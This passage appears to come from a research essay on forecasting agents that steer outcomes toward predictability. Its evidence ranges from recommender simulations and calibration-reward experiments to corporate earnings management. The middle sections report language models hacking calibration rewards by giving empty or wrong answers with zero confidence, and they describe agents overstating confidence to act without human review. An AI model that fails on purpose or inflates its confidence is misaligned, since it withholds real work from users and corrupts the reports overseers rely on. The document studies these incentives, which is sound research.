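Q-learning sometimes failed this test even without selection. In three of five runs, the model went on cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. A model that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with high rewards, and Q-learning wrongly attributes those rewards to the current cooperation. The experiment shows that a method designed to ignore future rewards can still teach a model to give up immediate reward for later reward. Rewarding each forecast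 separately, without counting its later consequences, may therefore not be enough to keep a forecasting model from learning to exploit them.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted which type of article a user would click. Users grew more interested in whatever the system showed them, and types of user who disliked its choices came less often. In 20 trials, recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner than those without it, changed users' interests more, and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience.

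The researchers built the environment so that the simulated users would change under any recommender, so the relevant comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those with population-based training changed their users more than the others did, and below 60% they changed them less. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong models could exploit the incentive. If so, the problem would grow as models improve, although one simulation with a very small network is weak evidence for that.

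They also tested a remedy they call context swapping. Each model moves to a different copy of the environment at every step, so a competitor benefits when a model makes its surroundings more predictable. This brought behavior in the two simple tests almost back to normal, except in some cases with small populations and very frequent selection, where models still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It did not work in the recommender simulation.

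These experiments show that selection can teach a model to steer outcomes even when gradient training does not. They provide little evidence about how often this happens in practice, because the researchers made influence easy to find and applied selection every few steps. A company that replaces its forecasting system once a quarter applies only four rounds of selection a year, but one that runs thousands of automated tests on live users is much closer to the experimental conditions.

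### Agents rewarded for predictable surroundings

Other research builds in a preference for predictability instead of studying how one might arise. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents by surprise-minimising reinforcement learning. A simple statistical model tracks the situations the agent has met so far in an episode, and the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that this model gave to the next situation. This reward is the logarithmic scoring rule applied to the model's forecast. Because a fixed procedure produces the forecast, the agent can improve its score only by acting on the world.

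With no reward for playing well, the agents learned to play Tetris almost perfectly, because a tidy board stays much the same while a neglected one keeps filling up in new ways. Agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and simulated humanoid robots learned to brace themselves at the edge of a cliff. In a maze with pursuing enemies, an agent with an added bonus for exploration crossed unfamiliar corridors to reach a safe room, accepting more surprise at first in exchange for less later. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the method to an agent that sets energy prices. Adding a small reward for predictability made simulated energy use steadier.

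In all these cases, the trouble came from outside the agent, and the predictable result was also the good one. Berseth and colleagues say that in a static environment, where little happens unless the agent acts, their method may find trivial ways to keep surprise low. They expected it to do badly on most Atari games for this reason. An agent working on an ambitious software project is in a similar position, because it can most reliably avoid surprises by attempting very little.

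Neuroscientists and philosophers have argued about the same problem in animals. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, living things act to minimise surprise. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* discusses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection that the best way to do this would be to stay in a dark room forever.

Defenders of the theory reply that surprise is relative to what a creature expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* argues that animals have prior beliefs, some inherited, that make hunger and thirst surprising. Most animals would find being shut in a dark room very surprising, so they avoid it.

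The reply may work for animals, but it does little to resolve the concern about accuracy rewards. It depends on expectations that stay fixed and happen to describe a good life. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does better by updating its expectations, and after a week in the dark room it would correctly forecast darkness. Berseth and colleagues supplied good expectations in one experiment by starting the statistical model off with pictures of Tetris boards they wanted to see, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged its pieces to match. This produced the desired result because the researchers had specified it in advance. Accuracy rewards appeal to principals because they don't require principals to do that.

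### People who adjust to AI predictions

For a model to steer outcomes through its forecasts, people must also respond to those forecasts. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested whether they do in four online studies with 1,305 participants. Each participant could take two boxes, A and B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

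In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the guaranteed dollar when they believed that an AI system had made a prediction, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, larger study, the shares were 42 to 45% with AI and 15% without. Combining the two studies, Naito and Shirado estimate that AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The AI system was fictional, and participants were told nothing about its accuracy. In a third study, based on everyday scenarios, predictions by human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI predictions, so the effect is not specific to AI.

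The fourth study comes closest to performative prediction. In each of five rounds, 201 participants faced the same choice and then saw what the AI had predicted. The AI always predicted one box for some participants and both boxes for the others. Its overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado consider this consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

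At least part of the rise has a simpler explanation. Accuracy improved only in the group for which the AI always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty in that group, so anyone who took it alone got nothing, and people could have learned to take both boxes regardless of the AI's authority. The first two studies are better evidence that predictions influence behaviour. But even in those studies, participants did not see the prediction before they chose, so the experiments show the effect of being predicted, not of any particular forecast. An agent steers people by choosing what to forecast, and these studies do not show how much that choice would change people's behaviour.

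### Missing tests on current systems

A brief search for experiments from 2025 and 2026 found none that directly tests whether a language model or recommender system trained for accuracy learns to make people or events more predictable. Such a test would have to compare similar systems whose training differed only in whether the reward reflected the effects of their own forecasts on outcomes. It would also have to measure both how accurate the forecasts were and how predictable the outcomes became.

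Two recent papers on recommender systems address related questions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a platform temporarily showed users more of one kind of video. Their responses became training data, which changed what the system showed them after the campaign ended. The study also explains that a system that underestimates a user's interest in a subject rarely shows them that subject, so it seldom collects the clicks that would correct the estimate. A bad forecast can therefore remain stable without any steering. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to keep their tastes from drifting. If many users do this, they will be harder to steer than Krueger and colleagues' simulated readers, who always grew fonder of what they saw.

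The evidence for language models is even more indirect. Hudson trained small models that learned to manipulate a decision-maker, but only in a toy environment, to test a remedy. The closest work on large models concerns a model's stated confidence in its own answer. The model can make a low confidence accurate by answering wrong on purpose, without anyone having to react to the forecast.

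## Language models that answer wrongly to make their confidence accurate

Developers often ask a language model to state how confident it is in its answer. A model that answers a question and adds "60%" is forecasting whether its answer is right, and it also controls the outcome because it chooses the answer. If developers reward accurate confidence, the model can get a higher reward by judging its answers better. It can also do so by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, which is called confidence reward hacking.

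Testing language models for wrong answers given to make their confidence accurate directly shows whether training teaches a model to make outcomes predictable at the principal's expense. Developers can check every answer, and they usually train these models by reinforcement learning on the resulting scores, which is the method most likely to reward steering outcomes.

### When a wrong answer earns more

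Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. Under the Brier rule, if it tries to answer correctly and states 60% confidence, it scores −0.24 on average. If it writes nonsense and states zero confidence, it scores 0, and it can do this on any question. An answer certain to be correct, stated with full confidence, would also score 0, but the model can't always find one.

Developers can counter this by adding one point for a correct answer. Let c be the stated confidence and k the weight on the Brier score. A correct answer then earns 1 − k(1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −kc². A model that has a chance p of being right, and says so honestly, expects

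p − k·p(1 − p).

With k = 1 the expected reward simplifies to p², which rises with p, so the model always does better by trying. This is the same rule as the Brier score with a one-point bonus for an on-time release. With k = 4 the expected reward is 4p² − 3p. This is negative whenever p is below 0.75, and the model then does better by failing on purpose, which earns 0. For any k above 1, trying is better only when p is above 1 − 1/k.

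The logarithmic rule gives a correct answer a reward of 1 + k ln c and a wrong one k ln(1 − c). With k = 1, deliberately failing with zero confidence has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 65%. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt. Deliberate failure earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Brier, k = 4 | Logarithmic, k = 1 |
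|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.54 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.36 | −0.07 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

### Rewarding correctness and calibration together

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with the k = 1 reward to correct overconfidence, and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Developers usually train reasoning models by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as an answer the model knew, and admitting doubt earns nothing.

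They prove that a model does best under their reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance of being correct. The proof extends to other proper scoring rules if, at every confidence c, the penalty for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being correct. Under the Brier rule the excess is 1 − 2c, which is at most 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. Under the logarithmic rule it is ln((1 − c)/c), which grows without limit as c approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is enough.

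The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question comes with several paragraphs of text, two of which are needed for the answer. Damani and colleagues removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn when it was likely to be wrong.

On test questions with both paragraphs present, the RLCR model answered 62.1% correctly, compared with 63.0% for the same model trained only for correctness. The RLCR model's calibration error was 0.03, and the other model's was 0.37. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct, after grouping answers by confidence. The model trained only for correctness gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%.

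RLCR also improved calibration on other tests. Among models trained on mathematics problems, the RLCR model had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics tests, compared with 0.26 for the model trained only for correctness, and got 72.7% of answers right, compared with 72.9%. On six datasets unrelated to HotpotQA, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained only for correctness. An error of 0.21 is still large, but the RLCR model also answered slightly more questions correctly.

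Damani and colleagues also produced reward hacking on purpose. They further trained a model that already answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly, using the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to write empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its share of correct answers fell to zero. Its calibration error was also zero, the best possible score.

The other case was an artificial guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown odds, and could either predict the next draw or answer "−1" with zero confidence. When it was rewarded for correctness plus the logarithmic score, it answered "−1" almost every time. When the Brier score replaced the logarithmic score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

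When they used the logarithmic version on HotpotQA, however, the model still answered 59.5% of questions correctly. They concluded that a reward that is hackable in theory may not lead to hacking in practice, depending on the data and the model's size.

### Which rewards a model can exploit

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out in general which rewards are "non-hackable", meaning that honest confidence is optimal and a better chance of being correct never lowers the expected reward. In their notation, an answer given with confidence c earns f(c) if it is correct and g(c) if it is wrong. Unlike Damani and colleagues, they let the bonus for being correct vary with the stated confidence.

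For smooth f and g, they prove that a reward is non-hackable exactly when it meets three conditions:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are the same function, which they call h(c).
2. h(c) is never positive.
3. As c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

The first two conditions make honest confidence optimal. They also mean that f rises with confidence and g falls, so greater confidence raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one. If h is always strictly negative, honest confidence is the only optimum.

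The third condition preserves the model's incentive to answer correctly. A model that reports its true confidence c has an expected reward of c·f(c) + (1 − c)·g(c). The slope of this reward is f(c) − g(c), the gain from being correct instead of wrong. Because f rises and g falls as confidence increases, the gain is smallest at zero confidence, so a developer has to check only that point. With a Brier weight of k, a correct answer at zero confidence earns 1 − k and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward is safe only if k is at most 1.

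If the third condition fails, a model can also gain by sabotaging part of its work. With k = 4, a model with a 30% chance of being correct has an expected reward of −0.54. If it tries only a third of the time and writes gibberish otherwise, its chance of being correct falls to 10%, and reporting that chance honestly gives it an expected reward of −0.26. Giving up entirely would raise the reward further, but each smaller reduction in its chance of being correct also raises it.

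### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model that Damani and colleagues used. They trained it separately on four datasets. Two of them, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, contain mathematics problems, and DeepMath's are meant to be difficult. The other two were the original HotpotQA and a modified version like the one in the RLCR experiment. In the modified version, "easy" questions came with both relevant sources, "medium" ones with one and "hard" ones with neither.

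The model stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each figure below is the percentage of test questions it answered correctly, based on 16 attempts per question:

| Dataset and difficulty | Correctness only | Brier, k = 1 | Brier, k = 2 | Logarithmic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, easy | 95.4 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| BigMath, medium | 75.5 | 74.8 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| BigMath, hard | 32.3 | 31.2 | 31.9 | 27.5 |
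| DeepMath, easy | 53.1 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, medium | 39.4 | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9 | 39.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 20.2 |
| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5 | 41.8 | 23.2 | 6.2 |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0 | 20.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| Original HotpotQA | 65.7 | 65.0 | 65.1 | 64.7 |

The safe reward, with k = 1, lowered accuracy by at most about two percentage points. Both hackable rewards eliminated correct answers on DeepMath. The Brier and logarithmic scores without a correctness bonus, which are not in the table, eliminated them on all four datasets. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown", which counted as wrong, with a confidence of zero.

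On the modified HotpotQA, the model hacked the reward more on harder questions. With k = 2, it lost about 16% of its correct answers on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. This is consistent with the incentive, because with k = 2 giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being correct is below 50%. The model trained for correctness alone was above that threshold on easy questions and below it on medium and hard ones. The logarithmic reward has a higher threshold, and it caused larger losses at every level of difficulty.

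The break-even chance doesn't fully explain when the model gave up. With k = 2, it kept trying the hard BigMath questions, though it answered only about a third of them correctly. On DeepMath it gave up even on easy questions, where the expected reward for a real attempt should have been slightly positive. The k = 2 reward failed on the two datasets where the model trained for correctness averaged 42 to 45% accuracy across the three levels, and did little harm on the two where it averaged about 66%. With only four datasets this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that a model learns a general habit of trying or giving up as well as a response to each question.

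The HotpotQA results support this. The original questions and the "easy" modified ones are almost the same task, because both relevant sources are present in each. With the logarithmic reward, the model answered 64.7% correctly when it trained only on complete questions and 20.2% when it also trained on incomplete ones. Learning to give up on questions it couldn't answer seems to have made the model give up on answerable questions too.

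A model can be selective only if it can distinguish hard questions from easy ones. In the modified HotpotQA, it can detect when a source is missing. DeepMath's difficulty labels barely separated the questions this model got right from those it got wrong, which may be why the collapse there was total.

Selective hacking is also harder to notice than a collapse. On BigMath, the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on easy questions and nearly five on hard ones. A developer could easily blame that loss on an unlucky training run. Tan and colleagues warn that the overall share of correct answers might even rise during training while the model abandons some questions.

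### Why the earlier experiments missed it

RLCR itself uses k = 1, so in theory models should not hack it. Damani and colleagues tried only one hackable reward on real questions while also rewarding correctness, the logarithmic one on HotpotQA. They measured the result on questions with both relevant paragraphs present, where selective hacking does the least damage, so it would not show whether the model had given up on questions with relevant paragraphs missing.

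That is only part of the explanation, because Tan and colleagues' model collapsed on complete questions too. Damani and colleagues used a model more than twice as large, so fewer of its training questions may have fallen below the break-even chance. The two teams also used different learning rates and ways of updating the model. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and Tan and colleagues leave the question of when hacking appears to future work.

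These results are the best available evidence that a trained language model will make an outcome worse to make it predictable. The models didn't need to plan this or understand the reward. But failing was unusually easy, because it took only a single word. To make a payroll program reliably late, an agent would have to delay it over weeks, in front of colleagues, and it would stumble on that behaviour by chance much less often during training. The models were also small by current standards.

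### Search agents and the limits of k = 1

The k = 1 guarantee assumes that the model states its confidence honestly, but models usually start out overconfident. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that this matters in practice. They trained agents that search a copy of Wikipedia before answering, and compared the RLCR reward with a reward for correctness.

The RLCR reward lowered the share of correct answers in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The accuracy of a model with four billion parameters fell from 45.7% to 28.5%, while that of one with seven billion rose from 61.1% to 65.2%. Xuan and colleagues interpret the losses as reward hacking.

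The published scores for the smallest model support the claim that it answered some questions wrongly to make its confidence accurate. On Natural Questions, its calibration error, Brier score and ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones exactly match those of a model that states only 0% or 100% confidence. It would have stated 100% for about 31% of its answers and 0% for the other 69%. About 22% of all its answers would have been right, but none of those it gave 0%. If it had sincerely tried to answer that 69% of the questions, it would almost certainly have got some right.

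Overconfidence can explain how a model learns to answer wrongly under a reward that should be safe. With k = 1, a model that states confidence c when its true chance of being correct is p earns an average reward of c(2p − c), which is negative if c is more than twice p. Before training, the smallest model answered 34.3% of Natural Questions correctly with search, and its confidence when wrong averaged 90%. At those values, an attempt earns about −0.2 on average.

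The model could raise its reward by lowering its confidence to 34%, which would earn about 0.12, or by answering wrongly with zero confidence, which would earn 0. It can get stuck at the second option, because at zero confidence a correct answer earns the same as a wrong one. Answering correctly would then earn more only if the model also raised its confidence.

A smaller weight on the Brier score removes the trap, because a correct answer then earns points even at zero confidence. With k = 1/3, it earns two-thirds of a point. A model that always claims certainty then gains from giving up only when its chance of being correct is below 25%, compared with 50% at k = 1. In the experiment, this weight brought Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on Natural Questions back to 44.5%.

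Xuan and colleagues also designed the margin-separated calibration reward. A correct answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − c)²) and a wrong one earns −β₂c², so any correct answer earns at least one point and any wrong answer at most zero. This reward produced more correct answers than the k = 1/3 reward in all nine combinations, and the smallest model got 45.5% of answers right on Natural Questions.

If β₁ and β₂ have the same value β, the new reward is a constant multiple of the old reward for correctness plus the Brier score, with the weight k = β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the new reward fails Tan and colleagues' first condition, and honest confidence is no longer optimal.

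A developer who chose a model by its calibration error would have chosen the wrong one here. On Natural Questions, the smallest model's calibration error was 0.09 when trained with RLCR, 0.30 with the new reward and 0.53 with no calibration reward. The RLCR version answered about half as many questions correctly as the other two.

### How much weight to put on accuracy

With the Brier rule, the forecast-accuracy term should never weigh more than the reward for success. Xuan and colleagues' results support a weight well below that limit, at least until the model is roughly calibrated. The right weight probably depends on how overconfident the model is at the start and how often it succeeds.

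The logarithmic rule needs a small weight and a floor on stated confidence. Tan and colleagues tried a weight of k = 1/ln 202, about 0.19, and converted a stated confidence of 0 into a probability of 1/202. With these settings, a deliberate failure always carried a small penalty, and an honest attempt never earned less than a deliberate failure. The model answered correctly about as often as the model trained only for correctness.

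Meeting the three conditions doesn't guarantee good training. One of Tan and colleagues' rewards gives c for a correct answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. This reward is non-hackable, yet the share of correct answers on easy DeepMath questions fell from 53.1% to 33.1%. The relative loss was smaller on hard questions than on easy ones. Selective hacking would produce the opposite pattern, so the cause may have been difficulty in training.

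Another approach uses the calibration reward to train only the part of the output that states the confidence, so the model gets no reward for changing its answer to suit its forecast. Damani and colleagues tried this on a model already trained for correctness. It answered 62.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.08. Applying the same Brier reward to the whole output had reduced correct answers to zero.

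Sometimes a principal wants the model to abstain. A doctor may prefer "I don't know" to an answer with a 20% chance of being correct. A developer can build this preference into the reward explicitly by giving one point for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being correct is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. The model abstains below 75%, as it does under the k = 4 reward, but here the principal has chosen the threshold, whereas the k = 4 reward creates it by accident.

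Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable reward is a mixture of such quizzes with different values of t, plus fixed amounts that favour correct answers or are neutral. A model that states 70% confidence is in effect answering every quiz with a threshold below 70% and abstaining from the rest. RLCR gives each threshold a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count most. A principal who fears confident mistakes can put more weight on high thresholds. In the experiments, this tended to make models less overconfident.

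An agent can also overstate its confidence if it benefits from reporting a high number. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that may act without human approval only if they report enough confidence. Suppose the payroll company lets its agent release code without review if it reports at least 80% confidence, and the agent's true chance of success is 70%. Claiming 80% worsens its expected Brier score by only 0.01, so it will exaggerate if acting alone is worth more than that.

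The exaggeration is hard to detect, because halving it quadruples the number of releases the company must check. A reward that is safe when the company only reads the agent's stated confidence can therefore become unsafe when the company uses that confidence to decide what the agent may do.

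## What managers and employees do when paid to hit a forecast

Managers of public companies have been forecasting results they control for much longer than AI systems have. Financial analysts publish forecasts of each company's earnings, meaning its profit for a quarter or a year. Investors compare the reported figure with the analysts' consensus. Most companies help set that consensus by telling analysts what to expect. An executive can therefore meet a forecast by predicting well, persuading analysts to lower the forecast, or changing the result.

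A company can alter its reported result through an accounting change, such as lowering its estimate of how many customers will fail to pay, or through a real change to the business, such as canceling a research project. Similarly, the team on the payroll program could meet its 1 June date by calling the program finished and relabeling known bugs as future improvements, or by skipping the last month of testing.

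Accounting changes mostly move profit from one period to another and mislead the people who read the figures. Changes to the business's actual operations can permanently destroy value, and they more closely resemble what an agent does when it makes the world easier to forecast.

### What financial executives say they would do

The best-known evidence comes from a survey in Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal's *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005). In late 2003 they emailed it to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York. About 10% of the executives replied, from 401 firms that were larger and more profitable than the average public company. The researchers also interviewed 20 executives.

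A follow-up paper, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), gives the exact wording of several survey questions. Of the executives, 96.9% preferred smooth earnings to bumpy earnings with the same cash flows. When asked how much value their firm would sacrifice to avoid bumpy earnings, 78% chose a small, moderate or large sacrifice rather than none. The options didn't specify amounts, so the answers show how common this willingness is but not how much value firms lose.

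Graham and colleagues also asked executives to imagine that their company might miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. The table shows how many agreed that their company might take each of several steps, all within accounting rules:

| Possible step | Type of change | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance | Real | 79.9% |
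| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | Real | 55.3% |
| Book revenue now, if either quarter would be justified | Accounting | 40.4% |
| Give customers incentives to buy this quarter | Real | 39.1% |
| Draw on reserves set aside earlier | Accounting | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | Accounting | 21.3% |
| Alter accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions | Accounting | 7.9% |

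The 55.3% is stronger evidence of harm than the 79.9%, because those executives accepted a loss of value that was stated in the question. Cuts like those counted in the 79.9% may do no harm, since a company loses nothing by cutting wasteful advertising.

Executives clearly preferred changing business decisions to changing the accounts. One explained that auditors can second-guess a firm's accounting policies but cannot easily challenge ordinary business decisions. The survey came soon after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which may have made executives less willing to change the accounts, or to admit it.

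Another question described a project with a 16% return at a company whose cost of capital was 12%, so the project was worth doing. It would lower the quarter's earnings by ten cents a share, and analysts expected $1.90. On average, executives put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still report $1.90 with the project, and at 59% if it would report $1.80.

The 59% is an average of the probabilities executives stated, though Graham and colleagues sometimes describe it as a share of executives. Of the executives, 34% put the chance of going ahead below one half.

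The average probability of accepting the project fell from 55% for a company already ten cents short of the target to 52% for one fifty cents short. Executives who cared only about hitting the target would have gone back to accepting the project once the target was out of reach, so they apparently also wanted to limit the size of a miss.

In one example from the interviews, a prominent firm had four very valuable long-term projects and enough money for all of them, but took only two because its chief financial officer feared missing the next few quarters' targets. Another firm made an unexpected gain of $400 million on a sale and gave up cash to make its reported earnings smoother, paying for financial contracts that spread the gain over ten quarters at $40 million a quarter.

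Executives also adjusted the forecasts. Most of those interviewed said they guided analysts to a number below their internal target. Divisional managers built cushions into their revenue and spending budgets, and earned a reputation as "no surprise guys".

The executives cited credibility and reputation more often than bonuses as reasons to meet earnings benchmarks. Of those surveyed, 86.3% said that meeting the benchmarks builds credibility with investors, and 77.4% said it helps management's reputation outside the firm. Only 40.1% said it helps employees earn bonuses, about as many as disagreed. Executives may find it easier to admit to caring about the share price than about their own pay, but several pointed out that their bonuses depended on internal targets set above the analysts' consensus. They said that an executive who keeps missing forecasts looks incompetent or bad at forecasting,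 and has trouble finding the next job.

### Research spending at firms that just meet forecasts

Survey answers don't show actual losses. Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, looked for signs of the same behaviour in company accounts. He linked analysts' forecasts to the finances of about 1,500 US public companies between 1990 and 2018, and compared companies that just met the forecast with those that just missed it. Profits cluster at or just above the forecast, and narrow misses are rare.

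Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the companies that just met their forecasts. Their patents grew about 23% less over the next four years, which suggests that they did less research rather than just relabelling the spending.

Accounting rules help explain why managers would cut research rather than capital spending. A US company must subtract research spending from its profit immediately, but it spreads the cost of buildings and machines over many years. Cutting research therefore raises this year's profit far more than cutting capital spending. Terry found no clear difference in capital spending growth between the two groups.

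He warns that the comparison does not prove causation. A company that spends less on research for an unrelated reason will also report a higher profit, and may land just above its forecast without aiming for it. The bunching and the contrast with capital spending make deliberate cuts the more likely explanation, but they do not show how large those cuts were.

The executives had an incentive to meet the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that narrowly met it earned 3.6% more than those at companies that narrowly missed it. They were also 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year, when the average departure rate was 12.3%.

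Customers may be worse off too. *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism* (Errico, Lavia and Pollio, 2025) found that firms that just met forecasts raised their markups, the gap between price and cost, by 1.3% compared with firms that just missed. Their customers also viewed them less favourably. These firms may be giving up larger future profits from their customers to make more now.

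Terry estimated the total cost using a model of the economy in which managers enjoy running large research programmes and would overspend on them if left alone. Boards restrain them by penalising missed forecasts. Fitted to the data, the model implies that this pressure raises the average firm's value by about 1%. It also slows economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers social welfare by about 1%, because other firms and consumers lose the benefits of research that isn't done.

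The gain to owners depends heavily on the assumption that managers would otherwise overspend. *The macro impact of short-termism*, an earlier VoxEU account of the research, reported an estimated loss of around 1% of firm value. The evidence that companies behave differently near a forecast is much firmer than any estimate of what this costs their owners. To judge whether forecast pressure does harm, a principal has to consider what the agent would do without it.

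### Bonus plans with a hurdle and a cap

Many firms also pay managers directly for reaching a target. In a common design described by Jensen (2003) in *Paying People to Lie*, the manager gets no bonus below a hurdle, often 80% of the target. Reaching the hurdle earns a lump sum, and the bonus then grows with performance up to a cap, often 120% of the target.

Suppose the target is a profit of $10 million, so the hurdle is $8 million and the cap $12 million. The manager's incentive depends on where profit is heading:

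| Profit the manager expects | What increases the manager's bonuses |
|---|---|
| Well below $8 million | Moving profit into next year, because there is no bonus to lose this year |
| Slightly below $8 million | Pulling profit forward from next year to reach the hurdle |
| Between $8 million and $12 million | Raising this year's profit, by earning more or by borrowing from next year |
| Above $12 million | Saving the excess for next year |

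Accountants call the behaviour in the top row "taking a bath". It makes results less predictable because it turns a poor year into a terrible one. A bonus cap makes results more predictable because it leads managers to hide good years. So a plan that pays for hitting a target does not always reward steady results.

Jensen's cases include changes to both accounting and business operations. Managers at a heavy-equipment maker shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands to book the sales in time for their bonuses, then finished the machines at great expense in a warehouse near the customer. Executives at a durable-goods manufacturer announced in September that prices would rise by 10% on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order early. By November the executives could see that they would miss their bonus targets anyway, and they announced the largest quarterly loss in the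 company's history.

Targets also distort the forecasts they are based on. A regional sales head at a drinks company predicted very low demand so that the target would be easy to beat, a practice managers call sandbagging. The operations staff believed the forecast, and the region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season.

These are anecdotes. Jensen suggests that ending such games could raise productivity by 50 to 100% where they occur, but he bases this estimate on Donald Roy's study of a single machine shop with capped piece rates. Roy spent almost a year there and secretly recorded how much workers held back. His estimates for the shop, published in 1952, ranged from 33% to 150%.

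*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984) reports a more systematic test on 94 large US companies. The companies' bonus plans typically paid a percentage of earnings above a lower bound. Standard Oil of California, for instance, set aside 2% of the amount by which its income exceeded 6% of its capital. Thirty also had an upper bound.

Healy studied accruals, the difference between reported earnings and the cash a business brings in. Accruals depend on estimates and timing, so managers have some discretion over them. He expected managers to use accruals to lower earnings when earnings were far below the lower bound or above the upper one, and to raise earnings in between. The accruals fitted this pattern. Changes in accounting methods did not follow it from year to year, but they tended to happen when a company adopted or revised a bonus plan.

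*Re-examining and Redefining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management* reports that later tests gave mixed results. Holthausen and colleagues (1995) could not replicate all of Healy's findings. Gaver and colleagues (1995) found that managers smoothed income instead of taking a bath, the opposite of Healy's result. The survey answers about the 16% project also fit smoothing better, because executives whose companies were already far below the forecast were still reluctant to report an even lower figure. Managers can lose their reputations or jobs in a terrible year, so taking a bath can be a bad choice for them even when it would increase their bonuses over time.

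Jensen's remedy is to pay managers along a straight line, so that each extra dollar of profit brings the same extra pay whatever the target was. A curved pay schedule can cause trouble even without jumps in pay. In one of his examples, a manager earns $10,000 at 80% of the budget, $12,000 at 100% and $20,000 at 120%. Meeting the budget every year brings $12,000 a year, while alternating between 80% and 120% averages $15,000. A curve that flattens as performance rises rewards steadiness instead.

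Straight-line pay gives a manager no financial reason to lie about a target, but none to forecast carefully either. Jensen also cites research by Schweitzer and colleagues suggesting that people will cheat to reach a goal even when no money depends on it.

### When a steady result is worth paying for

Some principals have good reason to prefer a steadier result with a lower average. Suppose a company with no savings owes its lenders $5 million a year. One strategy earns $6 million every year. Another is equally likely to earn $2 million or $12 million each year, an average of $7 million. If the company chooses the second strategy and the first year is bad, it cannot pay its lenders, and a bankruptcy could easily cost more than the extra $1 million the strategy earns on average. Suppliers and employees may also offer better terms to a business they expect to survive.

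That argument is about cash, but the executives in the survey preferred smooth earnings even with cash flows held constant, because of how they expected investors to react. Of these executives, 88.7% thought investors see smoother earnings as less risky, 79.7% thought smoother earnings make future earnings easier to predict, and 57.1% thought they lower the return investors demand. The survey recorded these beliefs but did not measure what investors pay for smoothness.

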